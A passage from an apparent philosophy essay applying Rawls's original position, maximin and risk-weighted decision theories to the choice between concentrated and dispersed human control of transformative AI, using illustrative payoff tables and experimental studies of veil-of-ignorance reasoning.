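Each average is half the sum of the good and bad cases, so A's is (1,000 + 5) ÷ 2, or 502.5. A party who follows the expected-wealth principle therefore picks A, with D second, C third and B last. The worst outcomes are 5 for A, 60 for B, 0 for C and either 55 or 5 for D, so a party who follows maximin picks B. In Rawls's table of gains and losses, maximin and expected value at even odds led to the same decision, but here B has the best worst outcome and the lowest average.

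If D's limits fail, its average falls only from 277.5 to 252.5, and D still comes second. But its worst outcome falls from 55, which a free citizen could accept, to 5, as bad as the worst outcome of A. The choice between B and D therefore depends mostly on how reliable constitutional limits would be against an owner with that much power.

Rawls gives liberty priority over wealth, so he would probably object to measuring both on one scale. The threshold of 50 partly meets this objection, because a party who regards any outcome below it as unacceptable does not have to agree that a large enough gain elsewhere would make up for it. A and C each have a possible outcome below the threshold.

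The columns also differ from those in Rawls's table, where the same three circumstances apply to every decision. Here the bad case is a different event in each row. Under A, the controllers neglect or oppress everyone else. Under C, somebody misuses a system that nobody is monitoring. These events need not be equally likely or have a probability of one half. Assuming even odds keeps the arithmetic simple, but A would keep its lead over B unless A's bad case were very likely.

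Assuming strict compliance would change the result considerably. Deliberate misuse would not occur, so C would lose its worst outcome and B's safeguards would mostly be a waste of money. D's limits would also hold. A would still have its bad case, because it sets no rules for the controllers to follow. The case for choosing B over C therefore depends on letting the parties consider that people may break the rules.

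### What the table leaves out

The table leaves out the controllers' own wealth. Suppose a society of a million people adopts A, and its single controller ends up with 100 million units in either case. Counting this fortune raises the average by about 100, to roughly 602, though nobody else gets more. This strengthens the case for A under the expected-wealth principle but makes no difference to maximin, because the controller is not the worst-off person. A party who counted every position as equally likely would have to include a one-in-a-million chance of being the controller, who also has power over other people that wealth figures don't measure.

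People without control can also fare differently from one another. A controller might treat most of them well and persecute a few, so that some people had 1,000 and others had 5 at the same time. The parties would then have to consider their own place in society as well as how society as a whole turns out. Maximin gives the same answer either way, since the worst position is still 5.

Control also comes in many degrees between A and B. Two governments might hold it, or five companies, or one company whose decisions need the approval of an independent board. Rawls says that markets disperse economic power, but he means competitive markets, in which no firm can set prices. He gives one branch of government the task of preventing "unreasonable market power". A few leading AI companies that set their own terms would not meet that standard.

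The number of owners is a poor guide to which row of the table an arrangement belongs in. Five companies could compete for customers on price and still act together against everyone else. If nobody could stop them, control over AI would be concentrated. A single public body could leave control dispersed if it needed the consent of several independent groups to act.

Rawls points out that any argument from the original position depends on its list of alternatives. If his parties fail to agree, they are left with what he calls general egoism, in which all people advance their own interests as they please. For AI this would presumably be an unregulated race, which could end in either A or C. The list also omits a society in which nobody controls the systems and one that bans transformative AI. If a ban could guarantee everyone more than 60, a party who followed maximin would choose it over all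 four options.

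## Whether the parties could know the probabilities

Rawls would not let the parties assume even odds, although doing so keeps the arithmetic of the four options simple. His first condition for maximin is that the parties have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities. This applies both to which person in the society each of them will be and to how an arrangement of control will work out, for instance whether a sole controller of AI will be generous or cruel.

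*Utilitarianism and the original position*, a handout for a Pomona College philosophy course, quotes Rawls on two kinds of probability. In *A Theory of Justice*, he writes that the parties have no objective grounds for assuming an equal chance of being anybody. In the later restatement, he writes about the probabilities of "the possible social circumstances" that affect people's fundamental interests. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, calls the corresponding dangers self-locating risk and worldly risk, respectively. Under concentrated control, a party might know almost exactly how likely he is to be the controller but have no idea how the controller will behave.

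### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi thought the parties should reason as if each of them were equally likely to be anyone. In a society of *n* people, a party assigns "the same probability 1/*n*" to every social position (quoted in Weithman 2025, *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*). If the people's levels of welfare are *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, the party's expected welfare is (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ) ÷ *n*, which is the society's average welfare. A party who wants the highest expected welfare therefore chooses the principle of average utility.

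The idea is older than Rawls's theory. Harsanyi points out that he used a device like the original position in 1953, four years before Rawls did. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* traces the equal chance to a 1945 article by the economist William Vickrey.

Rawls objects that the equal chance comes from ignorance alone. It depends on the principle of insufficient reason, which treats possible cases as equally probable when there is no evidence for any of them. The mathematician Laplace applied this principle to drawing a ball from one of two urns with different mixtures of red and black. Someone who doesn't know which urn is in front of him should start by giving each a probability of one half. Rawls says the parties would not rely on this principle for so important a decision, because they want their choice to look well founded to their descendants,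 though he doesn't say that using it is always a mistake. He thinks using such probabilities is a roundabout way of assuming the utility principle.

He also doubts that the average means anything. An ordinary expected value measures every outcome by the chooser's aims, but Harsanyi's measures each position by the aims of whoever occupies it. A party therefore has to add up the satisfactions of a monk and a gambler as if they were possible satisfactions of one person. Weithman notes that this problem disappears if the parties compare shares of primary goods, since they all value those in the same way. The table of options also uses a single scale for everyone, so only the objection about evidence matters here.

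Rawls imagines a slaveholder who tells his slaves that slavery maximizes average happiness, and that he would have chosen the average principle behind the veil even at the risk of being a slave himself. Rawls thinks this argument has the right form, because his own theory also relies on a hypothetical agreement. The slaves have to show that the parties would have rejected the principle, since objecting that nobody actually took the gamble would not answer the argument. A sole controller of AI could make the same argument to everyone else, and they would have to answer it in the same way.

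### One controller among eight billion

Suppose, though, that Harsanyi is right about the equal chance. If one person out of eight billion controls transformative AI, each party has one chance in eight billion of being that person. If a group of a thousand controls it, the chance of belonging to the group is one in eight million.

The controller's position would affect the choice only if it were extraordinarily valuable. It would have to be worth eight billion units to raise the average for option A (concentrated control without guarantees) by one unit. If everyone else were certain to get the bad outcome of 5, it would have to be worth a trillion units for A's average to match the 130 of option B (dispersed control with safeguards).

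A fortune of that size is possible, since a sole controller might own most of the world economy, and a party who cares only about expected wealth would have to count all of it. But a party who maximizes expected utility counts what the fortune is worth to its owner, and it is hard to believe that anyone could enjoy a fortune enough to balance the misery of eight billion people. So even a follower of Harsanyi has to judge concentrated control mainly by what it does to the people without control.

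A party who accepts Rawls's objection can't even say that they are unlikely to be the controller, but this doesn't change their choice under maximin.

The dispute matters more when a controller treats most people well and persecutes a few. If 99 percent of people get 1,000 units each and the rest get 5, a party with an equal chance of being anyone expects about 990 units and has a strong reason to accept, but under maximin only the 5 matters. Rawls's example of a few religious dissenters in a devout society has the same structure, and the size of the world's population does not settle that case.

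### What general facts could tell them

Rawls lets the parties use any sufficiently general fact, but he also says that probability judgments must rest on particular facts. These need not be statistics, as long as they help in estimating the relative strength of the tendencies at work. The parties can therefore know that a controller might tend toward generosity or cruelty without knowing how strong either tendency is in their own society.

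Most forecasts about AI seem too particular for the parties to know. One popular trend comes from METR, which measures what AI systems can do and found that the length of the software tasks these systems can complete was doubling every seven months. That is a fact about one industry over a few years. The parties may know the general fact that machines can come to do most human work, but they can't infer from it when this will happen.

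Surveys of experts have the same problem. An expert who names a year in which machines will outperform most workers is talking about a particular society at a particular time. If experts disagree, the parties would also need to know whose past forecasts were good, which is another particular fact. The parties most need to know how people with sole control of such machines would treat everyone else, and even a perfect forecast of the date would leave that out. Delegates at the later constitutional convention could make more use of surveys, since they know what stage their society has reached.

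The parties' general knowledge would surely include the fact that people with unchecked power often abuse it. This makes A's bad case a serious possibility, but the parties couldn't infer from it whether the probability is 10 percent or 60 percent.

A defender of concentrated control might reply with another general claim, that a controller who already has everything gains nothing by mistreating people. Utilitarians respond similarly to the charge that their principle permits slavery, saying that slavery never actually maximizes happiness. Rawls answers that such claims may be "only probably true, or even doubtfully so", and that the parties would rather secure their liberties directly than let them depend on speculative calculations. He adds that people who write equal liberty into their principles also tell one another that they do not wish the calculations had come out differently. Rawls's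 answer seems even stronger against A than against average utility, because A makes everyone's liberties depend on a guess about the psychology of one person or a few.

### A partly real veil

The original position is imaginary, but people today are uncertain about their own future after transformative AI. An essay in the Substack newsletter Forward Pass argues that this uncertainty puts them behind something like a real veil of ignorance.

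The argument starts from an analogy with travel. Someone who goes for a walk can expect tomorrow's surroundings to look like today's, but someone who flies off in a random direction should expect something closer to the average of the whole Earth. Similarly, the more change people expect from AI, the less they can infer about their future position from their present one. A well-paid American should shift her expectations toward the middle of the American distribution, about $30,000 a year after tax, and toward the world median of $3,500 if she expects still more change. The author thinks this uncertainty gives people a selfish reason to make society tolerable for a randomly selected member, and that the reason gets stronger as the uncertainty grows.

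The author admits that the rich may get richer, which would reduce the uncertainty of those who now have power, but argues that AI will change the value of wages, houses and shares so much that many rich people will lose their positions. According to the essay, even many well-off people in Silicon Valley worry about ending up in a "permanent underclass".

This may well be true of a software engineer who owns a house and some shares. It is less convincing for the people who run the leading AI companies or the governments that regulate them. They know they have a much better than average chance of controlling the technology, and anyone who expects to win has a reason to put off an agreement. The people whose consent matters most are therefore the least ignorant of their prospects, which gives them the kind of bargaining advantage Rawls designed the original position to remove.

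The essay's reasoning is also closer to Harsanyi's than to Rawls's. It says that Rawls's parties "will be randomly assigned a position", and its advice to expect an average life treats every position as equally likely. Someone who reasons this way might prefer high average wealth to a secure minimum.

Real uncertainty about who will control transformative AI could still make people more willing to accept limits on that control, but it doesn't strengthen the argument that the limits are just. Anyone can reason from the original position at any time, so if the parties would reject concentrated control, that is a reason against it whether or not people actually know who will have it.

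### Caution when the probabilities are known

Most people are neither as cautious as maximin requires nor indifferent to risk. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, offers a rule for this middle ground, called risk-weighted expected utility. The chooser lists the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best and calculates:

REU = *u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂)(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃)(*u*₃ − *u*₂) + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)(*u*ₙ − *u*ₙ₋₁)

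Here *u*₁ is the utility of the worst outcome, *u*₂ that of the next worst, and so on. Each *p* is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as the one with the same subscript. The chooser is sure of getting at least *u*₁, so it counts in full. The function *r*, which expresses the chooser's attitude to risk, determines how much each improvement on *u*₁ counts.

The formula gives ordinary expected utility if *r*(*p*) = *p*, and maximin if *r*(*p*) is 0 for every probability below 1. Buchak's usual example of a cautious person has *r*(*p*) = *p*², so a benefit with a probability of one half gets a weight of one quarter.

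She applies this to someone with a dull, secure job worth 4 who could join a start-up instead. The start-up has a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 1, a 50 percent chance of 4, a 29 percent chance of 6 and a 1 percent chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify the move. With the *p*² weighting, the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, so the cautious person keeps the job.

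Buchak accepts Harsanyi's assumption that each party has an equal chance of being anyone, but thinks the parties should be cautious on behalf of others. Someone choosing between two medical treatments for a stranger, without knowing how the stranger feels about risk, should normally pick the safer one if they are otherwise about equally good. The parties should therefore adopt the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. She concludes that everyone's interests should count, but those of worse-off people should count for more.

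At even odds, the *p*² weighting gives these results for options A and B, if one treats the invented figures as utilities:

- A: 5 + 0.25 × (1,000 − 5) = 253.75
- B: 60 + 0.25 × (200 − 60) = 95

So a party with this fairly cautious attitude still chooses A by a wide margin. The next table adds a more extreme weighting, *p*⁴, and option D, in which one owner is subject to constitutional limits and everyone has a guaranteed income. The figures for D assume that the limits hold.

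| Weighting | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* (expected utility) | 502.5 | 130 | 277.5 |
| *p*² | 253.75 | 95 | 166.25 |
| *p*⁴ | 67.19 | 68.75 | 82.81 |
| Maximin | 5 | 60 | 55 |

B only just beats A under *p*⁴, and D beats both. A party with that attitude would value an even chance of winning $1,000 at $62.50. Buchak thinks there is no precise line between reasonable and unreasonable attitudes to risk, though someone who never leaves home for fear of a car accident is clearly unreasonable. *p*⁴ is probably quite close to the line. Rawls also says his argument must not depend on an unusual dislike of risk, and should persuade anyone whose aversion to uncertainty is "within the normal range".

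The choice between A and B depends on the probabilities as much as on the parties' attitude to risk. Suppose the good case has the same probability under A and B. A party who maximizes expected utility chooses B only if this probability is below about 6.4 percent, while a party with the *p*² weighting chooses B if it is below about 25 percent. Under Buchak's rule, the parties therefore choose B if they think a sole controller is at least three times as likely to be bad as good. General facts about politics don't obviously support such a definite ratio, though some people do believe this about absolute power.

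### Caution when they are not

Buchak's parties know the probabilities exactly, while Rawls's are completely ignorant of them. In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) looks for a compromise in which the parties have some beliefs about the probabilities but are not confident in them.

He uses two coins to explain why this matters. The first is fair, and has come up heads exactly half the time in many tosses. The second has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. You win $10 if the coin you choose comes up heads. Most people would put the probability of heads at one half in both cases, but many would pay more to bet on the fair coin. In experiments on similar choices, students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives have all shown this preference for known chances, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

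Stefánsson argues that aversion to unknown chances is a kind of risk aversion. Suppose one coin gives a one-half chance of winning, and another gives a chance of either 0 or 1, but we don't know which. Someone who prefers the first coin is avoiding a wider spread of possible chances. If the parties should adopt the most cautious reasonable attitude, as Buchak thinks, they should therefore avoid unknown chances too.

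Concentrated control resembles the second coin. The controller already has a certain character, whether or not anyone else knows it, and everyone's future depends on it at once. This comparison goes beyond Stefánsson's paper, which is about the chance of belonging to one social group or another. He also sets aside rights and liberties and considers only how welfare should be distributed. His argument supports a form of egalitarianism in which a person's being well off can have less value if others are badly off.

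A simpler rule than his shows how much unknown probabilities could matter for A and B. Suppose the parties know only that the good case has a probability between 10 and 90 percent under each option, and they cautiously use the lower figure. Under expected utility, A is worth 104.5 and B 74, so they still choose A. But if they also use the *p*² weighting, A is worth 14.95 and B 61.4. B also beats D, which is worth 59.45 with its limits intact.

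This is the most plausible way to reach B without maximin. The parties only have to be moderately cautious and unable to rule out a chance as high as 75 percent that a sole controller would be bad. They don't have to believe that a sole controller would probably be bad.

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak distinguishes these two kinds of caution and argues that aversion to risk is the better basis for worst-case reasoning. The example partly supports her, because aversion to unknown chances isn't enough to reject A here and would no longer apply if someone worked out the chances.

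### Two objections to Buchak

Nebel objects that Buchak's parties mix up the two kinds of risk. A party behind the veil treats each combination of a person and a state of the world as a separate possibility, and applies the risk weighting to all of them together. Nebel shows that this can lead to choices that are worse for everyone, or worse however the world turns out.

His example has two people, Cat and Dan, and two equally likely states of the world. The figures are levels of welfare.

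| Prospect | State 1: Cat, Dan | State 2: Cat, Dan |
|---|---|---|
| C | 20, 20 | 50, 10 |
| E | 10, 20 | 50, 20 |
| F | 46, 10 | 10, 46 |

These letters are Nebel's and do not refer to the options for AI. His weights are equivalent to *p*². With two people or two states, the worse outcome gets a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4.

A party who might be either person in either state values F at 19 and both C and E at 17.5, and so chooses F. But Cat and Dan, each considering only their own prospects, would both prefer E, which they would value at 20, to F, which they would value at 19. C also gives a better distribution than F in both states, since evaluating the distribution within each state first makes C worth 20 and F worth 19.

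This is a serious problem for Buchak's general theory, but it doesn't change the comparison of A and B. It arises when different people do well in different states. In the table of options, everyone without control does well or badly together, so it makes no difference whether one weighs the distribution first, the risks first or both at once. At even odds, every method gives about 254 for A and 95 for B. The problem would return if a controller favoured some groups over others and nobody knew which groups.

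Weithman objects to the equal chance itself. He argues that Buchak's parties can use it only if they know which social positions would exist under each principle and how many people would be in each. Under average utility, this depends on things like what wages people would demand for necessary jobs and how much they mind earning less than their neighbours. He suspects that nobody could know this in advance.

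Buchak had already considered what would follow if the parties could know the probabilities. If a law of human behaviour meant that a certain arrangement always put 60 percent of people in the upper class and 20 percent in each of two others, knowing this would not help any party favour himself. She therefore sees no reason to hide it from them.

Weithman replies that the veil has to do more than prevent bias. Any such law would probably hold only under certain cultural, economic and technological conditions. A principle chosen because of such a law would apply only to societies that met those conditions, and people could not use the principle to ask whether the conditions were just.

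His point about numbers is weaker for concentrated control than for average utility. Concentrated control means control by one person or a very small group, so the parties know how many controllers there would be without studying any society. They still don't know how a controller would divide everyone else into groups.

His point about criticism applies well to control over transformative AI. Suppose the parties accepted sole control because forecasts showed that the likely controller in their society was kind. People could not then use the principle to object to how that person got so far ahead, even if it was through theft or an unfair monopoly. Weithman allows that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions, such as how to distribute scarce medical resources, but control over transformative AI is not one of these if it belongs to the basic structure of society.

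### If the probabilities were known

If the first condition failed completely, and the parties learned that 999 out of 1,000 sole controllers would be generous, A would be worth about 999 by expected utility and 998 with the *p*² weighting. B could never be worth more than 200. Even the extreme *p*⁴ weighting would favour A. A party who still wanted B would have to hold that no gain could justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent subjection. This resembles refusing the job in Chicago for fear of a plane crash, except that here the whole society would share the risk.

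Rawls allows for accepting such a gamble. He says people will take great risks for their descendants when the probable gains, judged by objective information, are so large that refusing would seem irresponsible. He was not thinking of AI, but this would be a very useful premise for a defender of A.

If the known chance of a good controller were one half, the choice between A and B would depend on what the figures measure. They are units of wealth, and 1,000 need not be five times as good for a free citizen as 200, or nearly seventeen times as good as 60. If most of what matters to people is already secure at 60, B could be the better choice even for someone who knows all the probabilities and has no special dislike of risk. If the figures were utilities instead, A would be the better choice under any weighting much less cautious than *p*⁴.

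## How much is to be gained above the guaranteed minimum

Option B (dispersed control with safeguards) guarantees everyone at least 60 units. Option A (concentrated control without guarantees) offers a chance of 1,000. Rawls's second condition for maximin holds if someone who is sure of 60 would care very little about gaining another 940.

### Why Rawls thinks a modest minimum is enough

One of Rawls's reasons comes from the priority of liberty. Rawls says the case for a secure minimum is "practically decisive" if the parties rank the basic liberties above economic gains, because they then have no wish to risk those liberties for more wealth. They rank them this way because they care most about being free to form and revise their own aims. A person with this ranking could still want a fortune very much, but she wouldn't risk her liberty for it.

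His other reason is a view about wealth, which he gives when he discusses how much each generation should save for later ones. The required rate of saving falls to zero once a society can maintain just institutions and the basic liberties, and it need not be rich to do so. Rawls thinks people want "meaningful work in free association with others", and that beyond some point wealth is more likely to hinder this than to help.

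In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls also wrote that as civilization advances, further economic gains matter less to people compared with liberty. The economist Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, called this an empirical judgment and left readers to decide how far to rely on it. Rawls later rewrote the passage to correct what he described as a serious mistake in the argument for the priority of liberty.

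Arrow was right that the claim is empirical, because how much extra wealth matters depends partly on what it can buy. Transformative AI might change that a great deal.

### A small loss for a large gain

Rawls accepts that maximin would be irrational if it made people give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss. He considers a similar objection to the difference principle, that it seems extraordinary to allow or forbid a billion-dollar gain for the well-off depending on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny.

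Rawls replies that such cases can't arise in a society that also satisfies his other principles. High earnings there presumably cover the cost of training or meet an organizational need, so they benefit everyone. If education and careers are open to all, more people acquire the scarce skills and pay differences shrink. He also relies on a competitive economy, and he acknowledges that his choice of principles depends on general facts like these.

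Arrow found the reply unconvincing even for the economy of the 1970s. A government can cut taxes on high incomes and cut welfare payments at the same time, which helps the rich at the expense of the poor. Transformative AI would probably weaken the reply further. The income from owning a system that does most of a society's work would not come from a scarce skill, so other people could not compete it away by going to college.

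The choice between A and B makes a large difference to the minimum, since people have only 5 units in A's bad case and 60 in B's. The choice between B and option D (concentrated ownership under constitutional limits and an income floor) is closer to Rawls's example. If D's limits hold, its outcomes are 500 and 55, against 200 and 60 for B. Maximin then requires the parties to choose B, giving up a possible 300 units to avoid a possible loss of 5, even though both minimums are above the 50 that a free citizen could accept.

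Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote R. M. Hare's comparison with fire insurance in *Choosing Justice* (1992). Hare points out that people insure their houses because losing one with no money to replace it would be a calamity, and that this is a different strategy from making the worst outcome as good as possible. In a society rich enough to give even its least advantaged members a more than acceptable life, the insurance strategy would accept a small loss to them for a large gain to others, which maximin would forbid. If D's limits were completely reliable, Hare's reasoning would favour D.

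### How quickly wealth loses its value

The second condition is about how fast the value of further gains falls. Suppose the good case has the same probability, *p*, under A and B. If every unit is worth the same, A is better, as before, whenever *p* is above about 6.4 percent.

Now suppose that utility is the natural logarithm of the number of units, a common assumption in economics about income. Each doubling then adds the same amount of utility, whether it is from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000. A is better than B if

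*p* ln 1,000 + (1 − *p*) ln 5 > *p* ln 200 + (1 − *p*) ln 60

A gives five times as much as B in the good case and one twelfth as much in the bad case, so the inequality simplifies to *p* ln 5 > (1 − *p*) ln 12. This is true when *p* is above about 61 percent.

The next table adds a third formula, −1/*x*, under which utility rises steeply at first and then barely rises. The middle column compares the value of going from 60 units to 1,000 with the value of going from 5 to 60.

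| Utility of *x* units | Value of 60 → 1,000 relative to 5 → 60 | A beats B if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 17 | 6.4% |
| ln *x* | 1.1 | 61% |
| −1/*x* | 0.09 | 98% |

All three rows describe people who maximize expected utility and give bad outcomes no extra weight. They disagree about A only because they disagree about how much a rich person gains from becoming richer. At even odds, the person who values every unit equally chooses A over B, and the other two choose B.

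Rawls's condition requires something like the bottom row. A person with logarithmic utility still cares a good deal about gains above 60, since going from 60 to 1,000 is worth slightly more to her than going from 5 to 60. She rejects A at even odds, but she would accept it if she thought two out of three sole controllers would be generous. At even odds she would also prefer D to B if D's limits were sure to hold, since D would then be worth as much to her as a certain 166 units, compared with 110 for B and 71 for A.

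The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so the same person would reject option C (dispersed control without safeguards) however small the chance of its worst outcome. This quirk of the formula is a weak argument against C, since most people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits.

With logarithmic utility, the choice between A and B depends only on the ratios between outcomes. If everyone were ten times richer in every case, the threshold for choosing A over B would still be 61 percent. General abundance therefore does not by itself make people more or less cautious. It matters whether the new wealth raises the minimum, and whether it buys things that people stop wanting once they have enough.

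### Cures and longer lives

A longer life may be a gain above the guaranteed minimum that people care about a great deal. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) think technology might stop aging from limiting how long people live, plausibly not long after machines come to greatly exceed human intelligence. For people who care a lot about their own survival or their family's, the appeal of any path to this technology may depend on whether it arrives in time to save them.

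A tenth house is worth much less to its owner than the first, but a healthy decade after eighty may be worth nearly as much as the decade before it. If the good case under A consists largely of extra years of life, the top row of the table may be more accurate than the other two.

B's safeguards also slow growth, which presumably delays its benefits. If they delay a cure for some cancer by ten years, the people who die of it in that time lose the years of life the cure would have given them. The parties don't know which generation they belong to, so each has to consider being one of these people. Someone dying of a disease that faster research would have cured could hardly call her minimum satisfactory, so gains above it would matter to her.

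Rawls's theory does not easily handle a world in which lifespan depends mainly on who can get which treatment. Rawls treats health as a natural good, which institutions influence but do not directly control, but in such a world health would be much more like income. Maximin also handles medicine badly. Arrow imagines treatments that barely keep people alive, with little satisfaction, and cost so much that everyone else becomes poor. Maximin apparently requires a society to provide them.

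*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, offers a little evidence about how people weigh years of life behind a veil. Participants were asked to decide who should get a scarce ventilator while imagining they did not know whether they were younger or older. In studies of 414 and 1,276 people, this shifted preferences toward saving younger patients, and older participants reversed their opposition to favouring the young. Participants may have wanted to save as many years of life as possible, but maximin could give the same answer, since a person who dies young has had the shortest life.

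A defender of B can reply that A's controllers might keep the cures for themselves, and that a longer life under a cruel controller means more time to suffer. B's safeguards could also be lighter for medical research than for weapons. These points make the disadvantage of caution smaller but don't remove it, because some delay would probably remain.

### What abundance does to the minimum

Enough economic growth could make even a cautious arrangement generous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5 percent of world output would give everyone $40,000 a year. Paying that to 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its size when they made the calculation.

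This takes about six doublings. Output per person had been doubling roughly every 35 years, so six doublings would take about two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson argues that after human-level machine intelligence arrives, the economy could double every year or even every month.

Suppose it doubles every year under A, and that B's safeguards slow this to once every two years. B then reaches the $40,000 floor after twelve years instead of six. Six more years is a fairly short wait for certainty if someone only wants a decent income, but it may be too long for someone who is seriously ill.

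Abundance also strengthens the case for A. Bostrom and colleagues point out that an extremely rich state might give everyone in the world an excellent life for 0.1 percent of its output. Whether it gave 0.1 percent or 10 percent would then matter much less than whether it gave anything. By the same reasoning, people would live well even under a sole controller who cared about them only slightly. They would live badly only if the controller cared nothing for them, or wanted something from them that money can't buy, such as obedience.

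Their point about power is more useful to B. They say most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of power over none, even though both options average one life. Since nobody is sure who will build the most advanced AI, or when or where, they recommend something like insurance for wealth and a fairly wide distribution of power.

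This supports the second condition better than anything about income, because control over their own lives is probably most of what people want from power. But it doesn't settle the choice between B and D. Bostrom and colleagues ask only that people keep a decent degree of control over their own lives, for example through inalienable rights, and D would provide that for as long as its limits held.

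### What people choose in experiments

Frohlich and Oppenheimer tested whether people behind a veil really care so little about gains above the minimum. They recruited groups of five students at universities in Manitoba, Maryland, Florida and Warsaw, and offered them four principles:

- make the lowest income as high as possible
- make the average income as high as possible
- make the average as high as possible above a floor that the group sets
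- make the average as high as possible while limiting the gap between richest and poorest

The students took a test on the principles and practised applying them to tables of incomes. They then drew slips of paper that assigned them to one of five income classes and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. After that, most groups had to agree unanimously on one principle, for higher stakes, before anyone knew their income class.

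Of the 81 groups that made a choice, 78 percent chose the highest average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and only one chose the highest possible minimum, which is how the researchers presented Rawls's difference principle. The floors averaged between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the North American sites, slightly above the hypothetical poverty level of $10,000, and about $19,700 in Poland.

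So the students did care about gains above the minimum. This is only modest evidence against Rawls's condition, because the sums were small and nobody could lose anything like a basic liberty. Many groups also kept the floor low because they worried that a high one would discourage work. "These floor things don't come for nothing", one student said. That worry would matter much less if machines did most of the work.

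The group discussions may also have contributed to the agreement. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes a laboratory experiment in which prompting people to state their moral views behind a veil made them less selfish but more divided about what was fair.

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five later online studies that involved AI directly. The researchers recruited 2,508 people and kept 2,101 after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense, and chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of helping the worst-off members or of collecting as many trees as possible. The other three members were computer programs, though only participants in the fourth study knew this. Some participants chose before they learned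 which field was theirs, and others afterwards.

The veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst-off by 9.3 in the first study and by between 2.2 and 4.5 in the next three. It had no clear effect in the fifth, where the researchers labelled the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words.

People who had chosen behind the veil were also more likely to stick with their choice. In the second study, participants chose again from a new position. Among those who had first chosen to help the worst-off and would now do better under the other principle, 66 percent of the veil group repeated their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position from the start.

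These results look more favourable to Rawls than the earlier ones, but Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, neither of which combined an average with a floor. Their participants also seem to have chosen mostly out of fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and their attitude to risk for 6.5 percent. Rawls's parties take no interest in how others fare, so a choice made out of fairness is not evidence that caution alone would lead those parties to maximin.

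A veil of ignorance does not always lead people to favour the worst-off. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* that it led to more utilitarian choices in a medical dilemma, a policy question about self-driving cars and a real decision between a more and a less effective charity.

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) reran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of the 33 groups of agents, 29 chose to maximise the average above a floor, as did 23 of 34 human groups in the original study they used for comparison. But the result depended on the set-up. With Chinese models, 15 of 33 groups chose that principle and 14 chose the highest minimum. With American models, the figures were 21 and 4. Deck and colleagues warn against treating such agents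 as equivalent to people. The models' training text also probably included a lot about Rawls.

These experiments on income and harvests all tested how people would share benefits, but no participant chose who would control the source of those benefits. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that later studies might look at an assistant that one group member appears to own, which would come closer to the question of control.

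### Who could enforce the minimum

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could count on the minimum they chose because the experimenters paid it. Outside a laboratory, a minimum is guaranteed only if someone can make the people who control the money pay it.

Owners and governments currently need workers, who can strike, and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Bostrom and colleagues expect very capable AI to replace most human labour and shift income from wages to the owners of capital. They add that automated security and surveillance could help a regime survive without the support of the public or wider elites, and its members could then keep more of the country's output for themselves.

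They do not apply this to their own example of a $40,000 income, where it matters a great deal. If a sole controller stops paying, people can't force it to resume by withholding their labour, because the controller doesn't need it. A court can order the payments to resume, but the officials who enforce the order may depend on the controller's machines. An income floor that a controller can withdraw is not guaranteed, however generous it is, so a party who follows maximin has to value it at what people would have if it were withdrawn.

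Income would also be only part of the minimum, since Rawls's includes the basic liberties and fair opportunities. He also thought people wanted meaningful work, and if machines did everything, income might be much easier to supply than work that anyone needed. This problem arises under all four options, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them, but it makes the minimum less satisfactory than it looks from the income figures.

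The numbers show how much enforcement matters to the choice between B and D. Let *q* be the chance that D's limits hold in its bad case. At even odds, a person with logarithmic utility prefers D to B if

ln 500 + *q* ln 55 + (1 − *q*) ln 5 > ln 200 + ln 60

which is true when *q* is above about 65 percent. Someone who values every unit equally prefers D even if the limits are certain to fail. Someone who follows maximin prefers B even if they are certain to hold, because 55 is less than 60.

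A constitution might well do better than 65 percent against an ordinary company. That is less clear against an owner with a reason to break the limits and the machines to do it. Giving citizens' representatives, courts or rival bodies direct control over some of the systems could make D safer, but each such step makes D more like B.

B's minimum needs enforcing too. The bodies that share control under B might not need anyone's labour either, and they could agree to stop paying everyone else. The figure of 60 depends on at least one of them having both a reason to object and the power to stop the others.

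## Outcomes that no one could accept

Rawls's third condition holds for option A (concentrated control without guarantees) if A could leave people in a position they could hardly accept. In the table of options, A's bad case is worth 5 units, well below the 50 that a free citizen could accept. But those figures are invented, so the argument still needs an account of what makes a life unacceptable and how concentrated control could lead to such a life.

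### What makes an outcome unacceptable

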